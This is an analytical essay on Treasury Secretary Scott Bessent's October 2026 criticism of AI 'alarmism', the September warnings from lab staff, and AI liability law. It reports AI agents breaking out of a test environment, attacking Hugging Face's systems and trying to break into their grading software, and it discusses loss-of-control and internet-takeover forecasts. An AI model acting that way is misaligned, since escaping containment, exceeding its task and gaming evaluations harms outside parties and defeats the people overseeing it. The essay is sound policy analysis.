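# Scott Bessent's October 2026 criticism of AI "alarmism without solutions"

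## The warnings of September 2026 and the people involved

On 3 October 2026 the news site Axios published an interview in which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that alarmism without solutions from some of the AI community is not leadership. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reported the remark the same day, along with Bessent's view that AI companies must own the risks of what they build.

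The interview followed a month of public warnings from people who work on AI, some of whom said it might kill everyone. During that month, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked the whole industry to slow down.

### Bessent, Amodei and the vocabulary

Bessent, a former hedge fund manager, runs the department in charge of US public finances, a job that doesn't obviously involve AI. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, traced his involvement to the banks. More advanced models had made them more afraid of an outage in the payment rails, the systems that carry money from one bank to another. Bessent was therefore worried about AI well before September, but his concern was a specific weakness in the payment rails.

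Amodei has worked on AI for twelve years. He and his sister Daniela were among those who left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and founded Anthropic in 2021. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), Anthropic has long presented itself as more safety-minded than the other leading developers. By September both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, so sceptics could attribute any dramatic statement about the power of their products to a financial motive.

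A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Only a handful of large companies build them, and people in the field call these companies labs. Many frontier models now work as agents. Someone sets a task, and the model carries out the steps by itself, writing and running programs and sometimes working alongside many copies of itself. Alignment is the work of getting such systems to behave as their makers intend.

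Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against their makers' wishes and nobody can reliably stop them. A badly aligned model that its makers can still switch off is a fault to fix, and the serious worry is about a model capable enough to avoid being switched off.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. If a model takes over part of the programming and testing for the next model, that next model arrives sooner. If it is also better at the work, it takes over a larger part, and the one after it arrives sooner still. The people who check each model for dangerous behaviour then have less time per model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that this process has made AI advance "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, and that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control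 the systems.

Anthropic's August safety report used much more guarded wording than Amodei did a few weeks later. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, notes that the company still gave a low rating to the risk of catastrophic harm from AI doing research and development on its own. It was less confident in that rating than before, and it reported "early signs of potential acceleration".

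### The Hugging Face incident and the July petition

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had broken out of the closed environment where it was testing them, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. OpenAI had not asked them to attack anyone. According to Amodei, the targets were unrelated to the assigned task, and the agents also tried to break into the software that was grading them.

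Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) give a longer timeline in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They date the first escapes inside OpenAI to May and the attacks on other companies to July. They say outsiders learned only in August that the affair was much worse than the first announcements had implied. They are campaigners, and their essay marks the anniversary of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so their strong wording deserves some skepticism.

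Amodei concedes that "no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal", but he thinks a group of equally misaligned, more capable agents could do catastrophic damage. Within six to twelve months, he thinks, such a group might be able to take over the entire internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. The Hugging Face incident is good evidence for the first claim, because the agents ignored the limits of their task and the containment failed. It does not confirm the timetable, which is Amodei's own forecast.

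About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that its models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests, and Meta later admitted something similar. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards.

On 28 July, soon after the incident, employees of the leading labs published a petition titled "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A few days later, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei, his Anthropic colleague Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to start Safe Superintelligence.

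The petition came more than six weeks before Amodei's essay, and its request was milder. The signatories wanted a working way to slow or stop AI development, but did not specify when it should be used.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke in similar terms that week. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he said on 29 July that he had discussed the "need" to slow down. In the version in The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026), Altman said that developers might have to slow down voluntarily so that society could catch up.

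### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's number

The warnings reached a much larger public on Tuesday 8 September, when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who is 27, worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability. He added that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior staff said so more freely in private than to the press. More than 100 million people had seen the posts by the next day.

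Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it rather than fake. He argued that researchers see the danger but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making that choice alone.

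In an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but he feared that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His testimony is therefore about incentives and private opinion rather than any particular breach.

Coxon also had an answer to the suspicion that such warnings are advertising. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested, which someone trying to talk up the company's value would hardly have done. He still held shares in OpenAI, so he did have some stake in the industry.

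Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon the same evening, US time. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reproduces the post. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that people at the company really did believe AI could kill all humans. His personal estimate of the probability was ">10% within the next decade." He said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising advanced models, added that more senior employees were generally more worried.

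Some coverage changed Hubinger's estimate. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept the "more than", as did the BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Maxwell printed the post in full but put a flat 10% in the headline. Her opening sentence also adds a condition, "without proper safeguards", that is not in Hubinger's sentence.

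Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, made the largest error, describing a "low" chance of at most 10%. Hubinger had put the chance over the coming decade at at least 10%, and had used the word "low" about the models that exist today.

Bessent repeated the number on 21 September, when he asked viewers of the business channel CNBC to imagine a current lab employee announcing "a 10% chance of an extinction-level event". Hubinger had written nearly the same thing, but with "more than" before the figure and a ten-year limit.

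Hubinger offered the number as a personal belief and did not explain how AI would cause extinction. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects that a percentage from someone with Hubinger's job title sounds to most people like an expert estimate, even though nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold cites the software engineer Bryan Cantrill, who thinks it is irresponsible for technologists to spread fear this way.

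VandeHei and Allen call the warnings impossible to validate, and they report the critics' charge that the labs are inflating their valuations and inviting rules that would favour the leading companies. They still think it reckless to ignore people who have seen models the public has not.

Gold's objection is sound when applied to the 10% figure, which shouldn't be treated as a measurement. But Hubinger also said that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence, and the objection doesn't apply to that claim. He was describing the state of his own department's work, and he is about as well placed to do that as anyone.

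Within a day, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and Darren Jones, a former British Treasury minister, called for an international treaty.

### Amodei's essay and the endorsements

Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. He wrote it because of the Hugging Face incident and the acceleration he attributes to recursive self-improvement. He proposed what he calls pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. His plan has three steps, beginning with placing outside assessors in each lab and ending with agreements between governments.

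Anthropic had already called in early June for slowing or suspending development. Amodei says he has changed his mind about the general idea since 2023, when he saw little sense in proposals for a pause because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about how a dangerous one might behave. Studying them then, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, and researchers can learn from watching them do it. He thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided the labs spend the time on alignment.

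Three rivals responded almost at once. Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reported that same Saturday on social media posts by Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX builds both AI and rockets. Isaac summarized the posts by saying that the three "agreed on the need for a slower pace".

Agreement on the need for a slowdown is weaker than the headline, in which the leaders call for one. It is much weaker than a promise, which would have to name a company and say what that company will delay or cancel. A chief executive can think the industry is moving too fast and still keep his own company at full speed for fear of what the others will do. Isaac mentions in passing that SpaceX had been increasing its spending on AI.

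Altman's other remarks from these weeks were also about the industry or the world as a whole. In July he said that developers in general might have to slow down. In an interview that Fortune published on 15 September, he said there might be significant risk if the companies and the world carried on as before, and that "it would be insane not to adjust the way we all work". Amodei went further by immediately committing Anthropic to letting the outside assessors in, but he too looked to the rest of the industry and to governments for the slowdown itself.

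Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said that AI is powerful enough to cause a billion deaths and called on governments to regulate it, according to 新浪财经's *贝森特批评AI风险警告是危言耸听* (2026), a Chinese report on the Bessent interview. He was describing what AI could do and gave no probability, so his claim does not conflict with Hubinger's figure. Gates does not run a lab, and he asked for outside regulation, whereas the three executives had spoken about the industry's pace.

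President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown almost immediately and dismissed the talk of danger to humanity as a hoax. On 29 September he and a group of company leaders signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Bessent's interview appeared four days later.

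## What Bessent said in the Axios interview, and whom he meant

Mike Allen, a co-founder of Axios, interviewed Bessent in the Treasury building for the site's video programme "The Axios Show". AI was only one of their subjects. Axios (2026) presented the full video, without mentioning AI, as a conversation about the Iran war's effect on the cost of living, Bessent's controversial line "I am the house", and his reputation as a "volatile" member of the Cabinet.

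Axios released the video on Saturday 3 October, but Brown (2026), in *Trump's economic tightrope messaging of strong economy, high prices*, dates the conversation to Friday, three days after Trump and the company leaders signed the Accord. By 2:30 pm Washington time that Friday, Axios had published another article drawing on the conversation, *Bessent compares Trump Accounts to the GI Bill*, in which Brown (2026) reported Bessent's praise for a new programme of investment accounts for children.

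Bessent was not responding to the resignation of David Robinson, a safety lead at OpenAI, because he made his criticism a day before Robinson went public. Robinson announced his resignation on the Saturday and said the company was moving too fast to be sure that its models wouldn't seriously damage society. The Chinese news agency Cailian put the resignation next to Bessent's criticism in a report that Sina Finance carried, so a reader could easily take the criticism for a response to Robinson.

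His words on AI also mattered more than a finance minister's usually would. International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) mentions speculation that he was a frontrunner for a new "AI Czar" post in the administration.

### The exchange with Allen

*Scott Bessent Compares AI Execs To Hannibal Lecter* (James, 2026) gives the fullest written account and links to the video at a point nearly sixteen minutes in. Allen asked whether Bessent thought the doomsday fears about AI were "BS". A plain yes would have aligned Bessent with Trump, who had already called the fears a hoax. Bessent instead answered, "I believe that we have to be prepared for every occasion." He then criticized the people giving the warnings: "this alarmism without solutions by some of the AI community, that's not leadership."

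Allen objected to the word "some". He said the chief executives, too, were "screaming for regulation" and warning that AI might slip out of their control.

Bessent answered, "Well, then they should slow down," and added, "It's kind of like Hannibal Lecter: stop me before I kill again."

Lecter is the cannibal murderer created by the novelist Thomas Harris and played by Anthony Hopkins in the 1991 film *The Silence of the Lambs*. Bessent did not explain the comparison, according to Vesti.az's *Бессент сравнил руководителей ИИ-компаний с Ганнибалом Лектером*, an Azerbaijani report based on the Russian agency TASS. He probably meant that the executives are asking someone else to prevent something they are doing themselves and could stop.

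The comparison suits that purpose poorly. A murderer who begs the police to stop him presumably can't stop on his own, and nobody would conclude that the police should let him continue. If the labs were in that position, the comparison would be an argument for regulating them. It works as mockery only if the executives are free to slow down whenever they like, and many of the people who gave the warnings deny that.

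Bessent uses vivid phrases about most things, so this one probably doesn't express a worked-out doctrine. Brown reports that elsewhere in the interview Bessent compared himself to an emergency room doctor and said that "the inflation Mack Truck" had backed over the American people. In September he had said "I am the house", casting himself as the casino and Wall Street as the gamblers, because he has information that traders lack. He told Allen that families with no access to investments had been living in "financial service deserts".

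The words "Well, then" make Bessent's advice to slow down conditional on the executives believing that they may lose control. He did not say that he shared that belief, and he was not recommending a slower pace for the industry as a whole. In the same interview he said "We want safe acceleration", his phrase for developing AI quickly while leaving safety mainly to the labs. The two statements are compatible if he believes the labs are not losing control.

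It is less clear how likely he thinks a catastrophe is, and his answer to the "BS" question did not say. Мамров (2026), in *Глава Минфина США сравнил ИИ-компании с Ганнибалом Лектером*, on the website of Russian state television, reports him as saying that the American system looks healthy enough for an AI catastrophe to be surprising. This is a paraphrase in Russian, and it does not appear in James, Stan or Axios's own news story. If it is accurate, Bessent thinks the danger is improbable but worth preparing for, which would set him apart from both Trump and Hubinger.

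Other parts of the conversation suggest that he takes some AI risks seriously. In *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, Brown (2026) quotes him as saying that the country was in a "hard scramble to the frontier" and needed to "start worrying more about resilience and defense, too." By this he meant protecting critical systems against AI-enabled attacks, a concern close to the worry about payment rails that first drew him into the subject. He also said that government reviews of new models were voluntary, but that the administration reserved the right to step in if a lab pressed ahead despite safety concerns.

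On 17 September, five days after Amodei's essay, Talk Radio 1190's *Treasury Sec. Scott Bessent Says AI Companies Can "Stop Any Time"* (2026) had already reported him giving nearly the same advice to slow down. Four days later, he refused the companies a liability shield, meaning legal protection from paying for harm their products cause. In October he added the complaint about leadership and the comparison with a serial killer.

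### How the words changed in the retelling

Brown's news story on AI for Axios focuses on Bessent's plan for the US and China to warn each other of serious AI incidents. It includes the advice to slow down but omits the alarmism remark and the mention of Hannibal Lecter. Stan, whose article gave the remark its best-known form, credits Bloomberg for the quotation. Many readers therefore saw the remark secondhand, without Allen's question before it or his objection after it.

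Stan's headline, "Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership", paraphrases Bessent and omits "some of the AI community". It therefore reads as a general rule about alarmism, although Bessent was describing particular people, whom he didn't name. The headline also omits what he said just before, that "we have to be prepared for every occasion". In the article, Stan quotes the remark correctly but introduces it as criticism of "AI leaders", a narrower group than the one Bessent mentioned.

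Stan adds that Bessent "echoed" Trump, and Bessent did echo him on staying ahead of China. But he did not call the danger a hoax in the passages that Stan, Brown and James quote, though Allen had given him an easy opportunity to do so.

The Chinese headline on the Cailian report goes further than Stan's and has Bessent rejecting the "AI doomsday theory" as pure scaremongering. 危言耸听 is a reasonable translation of "alarmism", but the headline leaves out his condition. He complained about warnings that come without solutions, and a person can make that complaint while believing the warnings are true.

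Cailian also reversed the order of the exchange, putting the Lecter comparison first and the alarmism remark after it, as if the remark explained the comparison. It left out Allen's objection, which was the sign that Bessent may have been talking about different people in the two answers.

International Business Times chose the opposite emphasis, reporting in its headline that Bessent sought to calm concerns about AI and acknowledged the need to "prepare for every occasion". On their own, this headline and Cailian's give nearly opposite impressions of the interview, though both rest on the same two sentences.

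The reports also disagree about what Bessent was answering when he told the executives to slow down. Brown says Allen had asked about executives who warned that they could lose control of their models. Stan and another Chinese report, from 新浪财经, say the question was about executives calling for regulation. Both accounts are accurate but incomplete, because Allen had mentioned regulation and loss of control together.

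If Bessent was replying about loss of control, he was advising companies to slow down when they feel they are losing it, which hardly anyone would dispute. If he was replying about regulation, he was refusing the companies' request for a law to slow them down and telling them to do it without one. Vesti.az reports instead that he was responding to calls for tighter control and slower development, which would make the exchange almost circular, since he would be telling people who want a slowdown to slow down.

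Allen's question, as James prints it, doesn't settle the matter. The Lecter line makes regulation the likelier subject, since "stop me" is a request for someone else to act. But Bessent's reply was short enough to cover both subjects, and he may not have distinguished between them.

Other differences don't change the meaning. International Business Times has "I mean, it's kind of like Hannibal Lecter", and Мамров has the same "I mean" in Russian, so James probably cut it as filler. Vesti.az begins the comparison with "but".

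### Whether he meant Amodei

Bessent named nobody in the passages these reports quote, and the journalists supplied the names. Stan and 新浪财经 both list Amodei, Altman and Musk, whom Stan describes as the executives who had called for slower work on the most advanced models. International Business Times mentions Amodei and Altman. 金融界's *美财长贝森特批评Anthropic、OpenAI等风险警告* (2026) names Anthropic and OpenAI in its headline as the companies whose warnings Bessent was criticising, but the quotation below it mentions neither company.

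Allen's objection is the best clue to how the remark sounded in the room. He told Bessent that it was "not just some in the community" but the chief executives as well, which would be an odd reply if Bessent had obviously just criticised a chief executive. Allen seems to have taken "some of the AI community" to mean other people, perhaps the researchers whose posts had started the September alarm.

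Hubinger fits that description well. Bessent had alluded to Hubinger's estimate on CNBC less than two weeks earlier. Hubinger had also admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which was about as close as anyone came that month to giving a warning without a solution. Amodei had published a three-step plan. If Bessent meant Amodei, "without solutions" was a strange complaint, though he may have thought little of the plan or not read it.

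None of this proves that he meant Hubinger. "Some of the AI community" is a loose phrase, and politicians often use such phrases to avoid referring to a particular person, or at least to be able to deny that they did.

It is easier to tell whom Bessent meant in his second answer. By then Allen had mentioned the chief executives, and "they should slow down" can only refer to them. Amodei is the obvious candidate because his essay had started the September round of calls. Cailian also cites him as an example of an executive who wanted the US government to intervene and regulate the companies, the request Bessent ridiculed with the Lecter comparison. The case that Bessent meant Amodei is therefore stronger for the Lecter line than for the remark about leadership, although the leadership remark is the one many people took as an answer to him.

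Bessent's comments on OpenAI in the interview also make it less likely that he was aiming at Altman, because he may have regarded Altman's company as an example of good behaviour. According to 新浪财经, he cited OpenAI's decision to shelve a new model as a sign that AI companies were listening to the White House. OpenAI had held the model back after internal tests raised doubts about whether it would follow users' instructions. But Bessent did not single out Anthropic as the exception. When he said that the people at the labs had to accept responsibility, he added that "the labs have come around to that way of thinking, too", without excluding any company.

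The administration had quarrelled with Anthropic before. In 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of "regulatory capture", which Market Briefs explains as lobbying for expensive rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Amodei replied that Anthropic believed in "working with anyone serious about getting this right". Early in 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a threat to the US supply chain, using a power the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries. The Star's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026) reported that in March the company won a court order blocking a ban on government use of its technology, after arguing that the move could cost it billions of dollars in revenue. In August, according to Fortune (2026), Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture against Amodei by name, and Anthropic disputed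 the account of what Amodei had said.

This history makes the narrower reading plausible, but the quarrels were with Sacks and the Pentagon. Bessent's own record with Anthropic was friendlier. In April, only weeks into the supply-chain dispute, he publicly praised Mythos, an Anthropic model, as a breakthrough in the race with China. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that in May he told CNBC the government was consulting Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and called them "very good partners". He made those comments before Amodei's essay and may have cooled towards the company since, but they don't suggest a long-standing grudge.

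Sacks also made a different charge from Bessent's. He thought that Amodei was frightening people to sell strict regulation as the remedy. Bessent complained on 2 October that the alarmists had no remedy to offer. He came close to the older quarrel only a few seconds later, when he used the Lecter comparison to make fun of companies that ask for rules.

Amodei was almost certainly among the people Bessent was criticising by the end of the exchange, but there is no good evidence that he was the only one, or that Bessent had him in mind when he spoke of alarmism.

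The accounts by James, Stan, Brown and Cailian quote no reply from Anthropic, Amodei or Altman. Cailian notes that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had recently been making similar arguments to Bessent's. Huang thinks that AI needs no new laws, and that companies should hold back a product until they are sure it is safe instead of begging Washington to intervene. Nvidia sells the chips the labs depend on, so Huang has an obvious interest in the labs continuing to build.

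## Bessent's argument that the labs must answer for the risk

Huang's advice to hold a product back until it is safe doesn't explain why a company would do that when waiting costs it money. Bessent had given his answer twice in September, first to a House committee and then on CNBC. He thinks the labs will be careful if they have to pay for the harm they cause, and that the government must therefore never excuse them from paying.

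### From the House hearing to CNBC

On 15 September Juan Vargas, a California Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, asked Bessent what the administration was doing about AI safety. FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026) reports that Bessent mentioned his department's own work and then said the government shouldn't exempt the labs from liability. He said the best way to guarantee safety was to make the creators liable for "what they build and generate". When Vargas asked for more, Bessent urged Congress not to give the labs "a blank check on liability".

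Bessent gave his reasoning in fragments, but together they form a serious argument. A lab knows its own model better than anyone else because its staff trained and tested it before any customer or official saw it. That makes the lab best able to prevent an accident. It also takes the profit when the model sells, so it can hardly complain about paying for an accident. As long as it expects to pay, it risks its own money when it skips a safety test.

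If the government took over responsibility for the risk, the lab would keep the profit but lose much of its reason to be careful. Economists call this moral hazard, as when a driver parks carelessly because an insurer will pay for the dents. Officials couldn't easily be careful in the lab's place, because much of what they know about a new model comes from the company that made it.

A company that warns of a terrible danger, goes on building and asks for legal protection is therefore keeping the gains for itself and leaving the possible losses to people who had no say.

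This argument doesn't depend on how big the danger is. Someone who finds Hubinger's 10% figure absurd can accept the argument, and someone who thinks the figure is too low should find a liability shield even more outrageous.

On CNBC on 21 September, Bessent presented the argument as a story in which the labs follow the employee's warning of a 10% chance of extinction by asking the government to "Take the liability off of our hands." Pringle quotes him as replying, "And we will not do that," and calling such a deal "good business for them, bad business for the American people."

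He applied the same principle to the Hugging Face incident, which he called the "responsibility of the OpenAI management". OpenAI's managers were in charge of the test and of the containment that failed, though people usually describe the incident as agents escaping, which can make it sound as if nobody was responsible. A court would probably also start with the managers' responsibility, because software has no money and can't be sued.

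Bessent also said that the labs "can slow down any time they want to", which many people who work at them deny. His argument depends on some version of this claim, since the threat of damages only changes a company's behaviour if the company can act differently. But the claim doesn't have to be entirely true, because a lab that can't slow down by itself can still test more thoroughly or keep its agents off the internet.

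### Who asked for a liability shield

Bessent told the committee that the labs were offering to slow down, "but please give us a waiver on liability". On CNBC he said the labs had tried this "last week". He didn't say which lab had asked, or where.

The closest match from those days is a sentence in Amodei's essay, which appeared three days before the hearing. *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* (Wright, 2026) quotes the sentence. For antitrust reasons, Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

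Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google met and agreed on a slower schedule for their next models, a prosecutor might call the meeting collusion, even if safety were their only motive. Amodei was asking the government to promise not to treat certain safety talks as collusion. That promise would not stop someone harmed by an Anthropic model from suing the company. None of the three steps in Amodei's plan includes protection from such lawsuits.

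Bessent was talking about creators answering for what they build, and the government absolving them of responsibility for a catastrophe. An antitrust waiver removes only antitrust liability, so his phrase fits it only if read very loosely. Perhaps he, or whoever briefed him, saw the word "waiver" and assumed it meant a broader release from liability. He may also have known of a private request, since his department talks to the labs regularly, but Wright, FedScoop and Pringle don't report one.

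Bessent could have cited several good objections to the waiver Amodei did ask for. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said on the day of the hearing that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of such requests from the leading AI companies. Alvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, saw the request as an attempt to create "a cartel of billionaire AI companies". OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company didn't think a waiver was currently necessary and had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks.

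Wright does attribute a similar view to Bessent, writing that he saw the narrow waiver as a slippery slope towards regulatory capture. But FedScoop places Bessent's remark about regulatory capture in a different part of the hearing, when he called for more American open-source models to compete with China's.

OpenAI had backed a liability shield five months earlier, in April, when it supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444. According to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), the bill would have freed developers of frontier models from liability for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage. It covered cases in which a model helped someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.

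Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, explains that a company qualified for the bill's protection only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published reports on safety and transparency. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that this set the bar "very low", because companies engaged in highly dangerous activities normally have to pay for harm they cause, whatever their state of mind. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

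Perversely, the thresholds could also have let a lab escape a lawsuit if its model contributed to 500 deaths, even though the lab would have faced an ordinary lawsuit over five. OpenAI defended the bill as a way to reduce serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses.

Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, who handles the company's relations with state governments, said that a transparency law should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". His position is consistent with Bessent's argument that the labs must answer for the risk.

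Bessent's story on CNBC therefore combined two companies. The employee with the 10% estimate worked at Anthropic, which had fought the shield, while OpenAI had supported it. The charge is fairer when applied only to OpenAI, since Altman also warned of significant risk in September, but his warning and OpenAI's support for the shield were months apart.

OpenAI's public position had also changed by then. Zimmermann (2026), in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, reports that both companies endorsed a different Illinois bill, which requires outside audits. The governor signed it in July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes how OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a safety law the company had once opposed.

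Anthropic's record became slightly more complicated in October, when a draft federal bill it had shared with some congressional offices leaked to the press. The draft would override some state laws on AI safety. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, defending the draft. Cimino said that the text "preserves the role of state common law on liability", and that its threshold for catastrophic risk "does not absolve companies of liability".

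This is a company's description of its own bill, and Mowshowitz, a commentator who takes the danger from AI very seriously, still found the override unacceptable. The override could affect lawsuits indirectly. A victim who can show that a company broke a safety statute can usually prove more easily that it was careless, and a bill that removed some state duties might make that harder. But this would be a side effect of the override, and very different from the request that Bessent described.

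### What the law already requires of developers

Without a liability shield, the labs remain subject to existing law, so the force of Bessent's threat depends on that law. No general federal statute covers liability for AI. People harmed by a model have to rely mostly on tort law, the rules, largely made by state courts, about when one person must compensate another.

The usual claim is negligence, which requires the victim to show that the lab failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Product liability can be easier, because a victim who shows that a product was defective may not need to prove carelessness, but whether an AI model counts as a product is unsettled. The law imposes strict liability, meaning that the company pays however careful it was, for a few abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. No established rule includes training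 frontier models among them.

Causation is likely to be the hardest part. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the lab will argue that the criminal caused the damage. That defence is much weaker if agents act without anyone's instructions, as in the Hugging Face incident, but the victim still needs evidence that is mostly on the lab's own machines. Wright notes that labs could also try the defence social media companies have built on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects them from liability for what their users post. Section 230 fits AI badly because the model writes the text itself.

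State legislatures have mostly avoided making such cases easier. California's SB 53 was the first state law aimed at AI catastrophes. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill's supporters traded away its liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them.

The Trump administration's proposals go against Bessent's position. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a national AI law. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the White House wants Congress to override state laws that penalise AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. DHInsights quotes a warning in the same framework against "open-ended liability, that could give rise to excessive litigation". These proposals are closer to a liability shield than anything in Amodei's three steps.

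It would be a partial shield. "Penalise" may refer to fines rather than compensation for victims, and the framework leaves states some of their traditional powers. It also wouldn't cover an accident like the Hugging Face one, which involved no outside criminal. But bioterrorism and cyberattacks by people misusing a model are among the dangers the labs warn about most, and in those cases Bessent's claim that "creators are liable" is hard to reconcile with his own government's framework.

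If Bessent wants the threat of lawsuits to make the labs answer for the risk, he should be sympathetic to a draft bill that a House Democrat proposed in October. According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, the bill aims to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages.

### The judgment-proof problem

Even a perfect liability law can't make a company pay more than it has. Lawyers call a defendant who is too poor to pay a court's judgment "judgment-proof". The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that if a possible harm is larger than a company's assets, the company treats the harm as only as large as those assets, and so takes too little care.

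Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab is worth $1 trillion and its next model has a 2% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. Extra safety work would cut that chance to 1%, reducing the expected harm to the public by 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. But the lab can't lose more than the $1 trillion it is worth, so the work reduces its own expected loss by only 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. If the work costs $30 billion, the public should want it done, but a lab that considered only its legal liability would skip it.

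This calculation assumes strict liability. Shavell found that the shortfall can be smaller under a negligence rule, because a company that has taken reasonable care owes nothing even if the accident happens. Under this rule, doing the safety work in the example would remove the lab's entire expected liability of $20 billion (2% of $1 trillion). The lab would therefore do the work if it cost $15 billion, which it would not have done under strict liability, but would still refuse if it cost $30 billion.

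The real gap is probably wider. Much of a lab's market value comes from expected future profit, which would shrink as soon as its model caused a disaster, so the victims could collect much less than $1 trillion. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares, and the managers who make the decisions would lose less.

Damages would be no use after an extinction-level event, the example Bessent used on television, because there would be no courts and nobody to compensate. The lab's managers would die too, which gives them a strong reason to be careful, but they have that reason with or without a liability shield.

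Bessent's argument is much stronger for smaller disasters. In his forecast of AI agents taking over the internet, Amodei estimated the damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. A lab worth $1 trillion could pay for a good part of that, and that prospect should worry its shareholders a great deal. The threat of a lawsuit also suits the ordinary harms that models cause today, so Bessent was right to want to keep it.

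Weil, who criticised the Illinois bill, has tried to extend liability to the larger disasters. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance, and punitive damages after smaller accidents that show a much larger one could have happened. Each punitive award would make a company pay part of the cost of a catastrophe before it happened, while the company still had money and the courts still functioned.

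The Hugging Face incident is the kind of case he has in mind, since it did minimal economic damage and ordinary compensation would be small. But in the example above, the harm the lab could never pay for is $9 trillion, and 2% of that is $180 billion. If a revealing near miss were ten times as likely as the disaster, a court would have to award $900 billion after each one to make up the difference, which is nearly the lab's entire value. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the actual harm. Weil's proposal would push labs in the right direction, but courts would have to depart far from their usual practice for it to work fully.

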